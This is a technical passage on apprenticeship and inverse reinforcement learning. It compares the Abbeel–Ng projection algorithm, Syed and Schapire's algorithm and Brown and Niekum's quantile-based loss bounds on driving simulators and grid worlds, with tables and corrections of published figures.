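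The published figures may also contain an error. The demonstrator's shares for the right lane and the right-hand roadside are 0.7058 and 0.2908 for the third style, and 0.2908 and 0.7058 for the fourth. Two separate drives would be unlikely to produce the same two numbers to four decimal places.

Abbeel and Ng never specified a true reward, so their study cannot measure an imitation gap. They compare the learner with the same two-minute recording it was trained to match, which tests the matching step but leaves out statistical error. A single demonstration is also too little for a useful guarantee, because with 15 features and δ = 0.05, even the maximum-norm bound allows a loss of 3.6 times the largest possible return.

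Syed and Schapire's simulator allows a stronger conclusion even without a true reward, because its designers know the sign of every weight. A learner that beats the expert on speed, collisions and staying on the road must therefore have a higher return. Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm for two experts, a fast one that ignores collisions and a bad one that drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road.

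| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

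The projection algorithm copied both experts' faults exactly, as expected from its two-sided guarantee. Syed and Schapire's algorithm beat the bad expert on all three features. However, it did equally well with no expert, so the improvement came from knowing the signs of the weights, not from the demonstrations.

The fast expert already drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so the game value v*, the improvement that the theorem guarantees, is zero. A policy with 1.1 collisions per second would have met the guarantee, but the algorithm found one with fewer than half as many. The theorem does not explain this gain, and another policy equally good in the worst case might not have it.

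### Bounds computed from the demonstrations

None of the sample-size formulas depend on what the demonstrations look like, but Brown and Niekum compute a bound for a particular policy from a particular set of demonstrations. They assume that the expert is more likely to take actions with higher long-term value, and that every weight vector with ‖w‖_1 = 1 is equally likely before they see the demonstrations. They then sample plausible weight vectors in a chain of 10,000 steps and keep about 495 of them.

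For each vector, the program computes the policy's loss compared with the optimal policy, then sorts these losses. The 95% quantile is the value that the loss stays below for 95% of plausible rewards. For 95% confidence in its estimate of this quantile, the program reports the 478th smallest of the 495 losses, slightly above the 471st that a plain estimate would use. If the expert is optimal, the loss under the true reward equals the imitation gap.

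Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds, with eight features, γ = 0.9 and policies from the projection algorithm. They compared it with the bound obtained by solving Syed and Schapire's sample-size formula for ε. The published values of that bound match γ = 0.95 and a failure probability of 0.95, apparently because of a mistake in entering the settings. The last column uses the stated γ = 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.05.

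| Demonstrations | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Hoeffding, published | Hoeffding, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.6 | 101.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.8 | 45.6 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.5 | 34.0 |

The largest possible loss in these grid worlds is 10, so every Hoeffding figure is useless. Brown and Niekum report that the Hoeffding bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound of 0.94 that their method gives from one demonstration, but the stated settings give about 11,800.

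Part of the difference is avoidable without any assumption about the expert's choices. For a fixed policy with known feature expectations, the loss relative to the expert is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

‖μ̂_E − μ(π)‖_∞ + H√(ln(2k/δ)/(2m)).

The first term comes from the data, and the second allows for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality. Here the second term is 17 for one demonstration and 5.7 for nine, so the bound can be informative after nine demonstrations if the policy is close to the estimate. Brown and Niekum used the first term alone as a baseline. This baseline was never below the true loss in a test on 200 grid worlds, but it does not guarantee an upper bound without the second term.

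The quantile bound is also not guaranteed to hold for every w. It exceeded the true loss in 98% of the worlds at the 95% quantile and in all of them at the 99% quantile, but the conditions were favourable because the true weights came from the distribution the method assumes and the demonstrations were optimal. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bound was often too low if the method assumed a nearly perfect expert. Assuming a less reliable expert restored the accuracy and still gave tighter bounds than the baseline.

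A driving experiment shows that the two kinds of bound can rank policies differently. In the single 100-step demonstration, the demonstrator changes lanes at random and avoids collisions. The table gives the bound on the loss, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-difference bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
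| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-difference bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator, and the worst-case reward depends only on lanes. The quantile bound gives the correct order because a reward based only on lanes would not explain why the demonstrator avoids other cars.
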